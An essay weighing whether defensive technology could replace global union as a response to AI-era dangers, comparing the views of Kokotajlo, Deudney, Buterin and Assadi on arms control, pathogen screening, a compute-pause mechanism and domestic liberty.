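Kokotajlo wants countries to govern powerful AI jointly because he expects defenses to fail against it. Suppose instead that defenses work. Developers repair most software flaws in time, clean air and fast vaccines keep outbreaks small, interceptors stop most drones and missiles, and power grids recover within days. A large nuclear attack would still get through, but states would otherwise be much safer from one another than today.

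### What pushes states together

Three things could drive states toward union. The first is the power to harm, which is the damage a state's weapons could do to an undefended target. The second is vulnerability, which is the damage the same weapons could do despite the target's defenses. The third is dependence on restraint, which is how much of a country's safety rests on choices other governments could reverse.

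Suppose a neighbor's missiles could kill a million people in a country if nothing stopped them, but the country's interceptors stop 99 percent of the missiles. The neighbor's power to harm is a million deaths, but the country's vulnerability is about 10,000. If the country buys its interceptors from one ally and has a month's supply, its safety also depends on that ally. If the ally stopped deliveries and a war outlasted the supply, the country's vulnerability would rise back toward a million.

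| Driver | Does Deudney's argument need it? | What successful defense does |
|---|---|---|
| Power to harm | Only as a cause of vulnerability | Leaves it alone, though the same AI may also improve weapons |
| Vulnerability | Yes | Reduces it |
| Dependence on restraint | As a result of vulnerability | Makes rivals' restraint matter less, but may make suppliers and partners matter more |

Deudney notes that realists often compare states to billiard balls, which can collide without breaking. He thinks nuclear weapons have made states more like eggs. His argument for union depends on this vulnerability, so if defenses could protect states again, his own theory would no longer require union. Supporters of defensive acceleration can accept his reasoning and try to make states less vulnerable.

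A state can depend on other states' restraint even when it is hard to attack. A laboratory that makes a mirror bacterium by mistake would endanger even countries that no army could invade. Deudney's theory concerns violence, so it does not cover this case well, but the danger still gives states a reason to want some control over what happens inside one another's borders.

### The case that defense is enough

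Buterin's link between easy defense and free institutions also applies to states, because good defenses reduce what states would gain from uniting. Suppose that without strong defenses, a union would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If defenses have already cut it to 0.1 percent and a union would only halve that, the gain is 0.05 points, one eighteenth as much. The states would lose the same amount of independence in both cases.

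In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives defense a similar role in a broader argument. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers.

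Assadi argues that any of three conditions could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong defensive advantage. If a practice helps whoever adopts it but makes the world worse, a world government could ban it, states could agree to avoid it, or a community with good enough defenses could refuse to adopt it and still survive.

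Assadi thinks a world government is possible but far from assured. Political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, yet no state has ruled the whole world, and today's international bodies cannot use force against governments that defy them. A world government could also come about through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration raising China's or the United States' share from 15 percent to perhaps 95. (If either outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would be closer to 75 percent.) The more technology favors defense, the larger the lead a conqueror would need.

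Coordination without a world government has worked better on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority to enforce the rules. States did something comparable when they limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

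Agreements about war are harder because governments hide their strength and cannot easily commit to keeping a deal. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might use its new land to demand more the next year. Assadi considers remedies such as having each side deposit money it would lose by cheating, or having rivals jointly build robots that enforce a treaty. He also describes a programming contest whose winner wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but accepted nearly empty objects as nuclear warheads. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. He thinks nobody should be very confident that future technology will favor openness over deception.

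He is just as unsure about defense. The sea protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, until other people built better ships. Some Andamanese still live much as their ancestors did, but this offers limited reassurance, because the most isolated group has almost no defense against a modern state. Its way of life depends on India's restraint and on an Indian ban on visiting its island.

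Assadi does not estimate how likely each condition is, but he shows how to combine such estimates. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, then

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong coordination × chance of no strong defensive advantage

where each chance assumes that the conditions before it have failed. If each is 50 percent, the total is at least 12.5 percent. Someone who relied equally on all three and wanted the total below 1 percent would have to be about 79 percent sure of each. Defense could therefore replace union in Assadi's argument, but he gives no reason to rely on defense alone.

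### What separate defenses cannot do

Defenders have to keep adapting as weapons improve. Ukraine's success against propeller drones did not protect it from jet-powered ones, and developers have to search their software for flaws again each time attackers get better AI. The continuing expense gives even well-defended rivals a reason to agree to limit their weapons. Suppose two states each have attack forces worth $100 billion, and each can block the other's by spending half as much on defense. Both are safe, and together they spend $300 billion. If both cut their attack forces to $20 billion, they could be equally safe for a total of $60 billion.

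Saving $240 billion is a good reason for arms control but a weak one for union. If one side cheats, the other can rebuild its defenses for half of what the cheater spends on new weapons, so neither side needs a common authority to enforce the deal.

Other defenses protect a country only if foreigners help. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, which tempts everyone to let others pay. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a special case using an imaginary island named Anarchia, where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is.

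Screening orders for dangerous DNA works like Anarchia's wall, because one careless seller abroad can defeat it. Hirshleifer found that people have less reason to shirk in such cases, since one low stretch of wall wastes everyone else's work. This is encouraging for countries that fear the same attack and can afford inspectors, but it does not help with a government that cannot afford them or that wants the pathogen for itself.

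Pathogen data raises a different problem, because a country with the data may gain little by sharing it. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the World Health Organization, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines its people could not afford. Vaccine makers cannot prepare well for a strain they have not seen. In 2011, governments agreed on a system in which manufacturers that use the samples give some vaccines, money or other help in return. The states solved the problem without a common authority, but it took them four years, which would be far too long during a fast pandemic.

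In one of Buterin's methods for funding public goods, jurors compare a small sample of projects two at a time, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to thousands of other projects. This could help donors spend money well, but it cannot make an unwilling government contribute.

Kokotajlo adds that armor is sometimes impractical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they could not give everyone enough body armor to make murder impossible. Between states, that approach requires someone with the right to enter a foreign laboratory and stop its work. Governments can grant this right by treaty, as they do for nuclear inspectors, but if a government refuses, the others must either accept the danger or use force.

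### Buterin's pause button

Buterin himself has proposed an authority that could overrule states. In 2025, he answered critics who feared that superhuman AI might be only five years away, before most defenses would be ready. His first choice was liability for the harm AI causes. If that was not enough, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

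Under his proposal, every industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of them would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could authorize one country's data centers without authorizing all the others. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

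If any of the three bodies withheld its signature, AI data centers in the United States and China would stop within a week, whether or not their governments agreed. In this one respect, the bodies would have authority over the states. But they would be very different from a world state, because they could not command an army, write laws or single out a country.

Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop dangerous AI, but it also makes it easy to stop useful AI by mistake. If each body had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly failing to sign in any week, the world would have about a 14 percent chance of an unintended shutdown each year. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to about 0.02 percent, but then two bodies could keep AI running over the third's objection. Buterin expects the ability to pause to do developers little harm. That may be too optimistic if one body could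 threaten a shutdown to get something else it wanted.

States would also need to check that nobody was making chips without the lock. Buterin suggests random inspections, and he later pointed out that the secure hardware needed for cyberdefense would help verify such a treaty. He worries most about armed forces, which would press for exemptions. If they got exemptions, they could be the only ones still making progress, which he thinks might be worse.

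He describes the pause as a stopgap, because something that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The world would use the time to build defenses. His own plan for a short timeline therefore depends on states accepting a shared restraint before defenses can replace it.

### Defense and freedom at home

Republican security theory covers threats from rulers as well as invaders, so defense has to protect people without giving their own government too much power. According to Princeton University Press's summary, *Bounding Power* claims that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union. Buterin, by contrast, expects liberty to do best where defense is easy.

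Deudney's main evidence comes from nuclear weapons. He writes that building and maintaining them has made states "monarchic and despotic", more secretive and less accountable to voters. A president who has minutes to decide whether to launch cannot consult a legislature. This is stronger evidence about launch decisions than about whole political systems, since voters in Britain, France and the United States have continued to remove governments from office. It also concerns weapons of retaliation, and most defenses do not rely on retaliation.

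Some defenses, however, must act too fast for debate. An interceptor that has to fire within seconds may not even leave time for a human decision. In his 1983 book *Whole Earth Security*, Deudney foresaw weapons so fast that people could no longer plausibly control them. He also argues that a state able to fill Earth's orbit with weapons and shoot down whatever others launched would in effect rule the world. So a perfect American or Chinese shield in orbit could create the hegemon that defensive acceleration is supposed to make unnecessary.

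Assadi similarly concludes that shields against nuclear missiles could make conquest a possible path to a world state again. If only one country had a shield, it might be able to conquer the others with its own nuclear weapons. If every country had one, the country with the strongest conventional forces might be able to conquer the rest.

Police measures can also concentrate power. Deudney warns that the fight against terrorists who might acquire a bomb has eroded individual rights, and the fight against homemade pathogens could do the same. War can concentrate power too, even when the state survives the attack. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law, so its citizens temporarily lost one of their main checks on the state. Martial law was a response to the invasion, not to any defensive technology.

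The effect at home therefore depends on the kind of defense. An air filter or a spare transformer gives a government almost no new power over anyone. A network of sensors that identifies infected people gives it some, and automatic weapons combined with constant surveillance could give it a great deal. Without Buterin's condition that defenses should not concentrate power, his program could produce hierarchy inside the states it protects. But governments buy most military defenses, and they have little reason to prefer the kind that limits them.

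### Deudney's program of mutual restraint

Deudney also wants to avoid hierarchy, and he sums up his remedy as "demobilization, deceleration and deconcentration". States would keep fewer weapons ready, need more time to use them, and make sure that no single person or government could use them alone. He would rather keep states from colliding, as an egg carton does with eggs, than combine them into a larger state.

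States would first list all the uranium and plutonium that can fuel bombs, which would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and stop producing plutonium. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. They would keep the equipment for this at isolated, heavily fortified sites with air and missile defenses. All members would have the same kind of site, and each would monitor the others'.

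The defenses help make this arrangement stable. Without them, a state that secretly rebuilt a few bombs could destroy the other members' sites before they could respond. The time needed to rebuild also helps. If rebuilding takes six months and inspectors notice after one, the other members have five months to negotiate or rebuild their own weapons, whereas today they might have half an hour.

Deudney would require several authorities to agree before anyone could use a nuclear weapon. One version would give a global agency part of the launch codes, which it would release only under agreed conditions. Leaders who broke the rules would face prosecution as individuals. He would also ban more weapons tests and open laboratories to foreign scientists, so that new weapons do not make old agreements obsolete. He suggests that leaders gather occasionally to watch a nuclear explosion from as close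 as is safe, so that they don't forget what they are restraining.

The union would have at most a very small residual force of its own, and members could leave. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts Deudney's plan with a "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber, which holds that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war. Weberians can object that if a powerful member of Deudney's union cheated or left, nobody could force it back. Deudney replies that the people who drew up plans for a world state in the 1940s proposed many checks on its power, but none seemed strong enough to prevent despotism.

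### What Buterin and Deudney still disagree about

Proposals for defense and for union overlap. Deudney's union includes missile defenses, and Buterin adds a treaty to his defenses. Deudney's launch codes and Buterin's weekly signatures both let an outside body block an action but not give orders, and neither man wants a hegemon. Assadi concedes that the line between strong coordination and world government is fuzzy. He cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its loose first constitution, in effect from 1781 to 1789.

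Buterin and Deudney disagree more about how long restraint must last. Buterin wants it to buy time until people have good defenses. Deudney wants it to become permanent and steadily more binding, because he expects the vulnerability to remain. Buterin may be right about airborne germs, since clean air could one day make most of them a minor danger. Deudney may be right about nuclear weapons, since nobody has a comparable prospect of stopping a thousand warheads.

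Deudney and Buterin also disagree about controlling invention. Deudney would restrain weapons research early. He would also give up large-scale settlement of space because he thinks settlement would lead to new wars and a harsh world government. Buterin expects such limits to eventually reward cheating. Both positions depend on how easy the cheating is to detect. Other countries can easily see a missile test, but they may not notice a small team training an AI model.

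Finally, Buterin and Deudney ask for different amounts of authority. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that countries accepted the United Nations partly because its founders kept it weak. He added that nuclear inspectors could be fairly intrusive because everyone knew they were looking only for nuclear weapons, and that it is much harder to set such a clear limit for AI. Deudney's courts, shared codes and laboratory inspections would require governments to give up considerably more authority.

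### A need for union does not create one

Even if Deudney is right that states need a union, they may not form one. He points out that many shared dangers are unintended results of what everyone does, so people have no enemy to unite against. The realist Hans Morgenthau took a gloomier view, which Deudney calls "tragic", that a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt they belonged to the world as they now belong to nations. By 2016, Deudney saw governments moving the other way, with leaders stressing national and religious identity while old agreements decayed.

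Defense may therefore be the feasible course. A city can install air filters, and a company can repair its software, without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Willing states could start some parts of Deudney's program by themselves. Those without nuclear weapons could teach their citizens about nuclear war, hold the ceremonies he proposes and press the nuclear states to join, but they could not dismantle other states' warheads.

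A partly successful defense might weaken the will to cooperate against the remaining threats. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Covid was a terrible political challenge because it was a medium-sized medical one. If it had killed 45 percent of those infected, he thinks, everyone would have agreed to shut things down immediately. Because it was much milder, people argued about whether to treat it as a plague or as flu. Defenses that turned likely catastrophes into rare ones could similarly leave governments arguing about how seriously to take the remaining risk.

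Successful defenses could make governments complacent about signing a treaty, and arms control offers a precedent. Deudney recalls that concern about nuclear weapons faded after the agreements that ended the Cold War, and that those agreements then began to unravel. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, defenses would cut it to 0.2 percent, and adding a treaty would cut it to 0.05 percent. The chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years would be 63 percent with neither, 18 percent with defenses alone and 5 percent with both. If the defenses made governments too comfortable to sign, the risk would be 13 points higher than with both, but still 45 points lower than with neither.

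The worry also depends on fear making states cooperate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. But they made the deepest cuts to their arsenals after relations had improved, and eighty years of extreme vulnerability have not produced a union. Defenses can also make agreements easier to reach. If a country could lose everything to ten hidden missiles, it must demand near-perfect inspections before signing a treaty. If it could stop those missiles, it can accept some chance of cheating.
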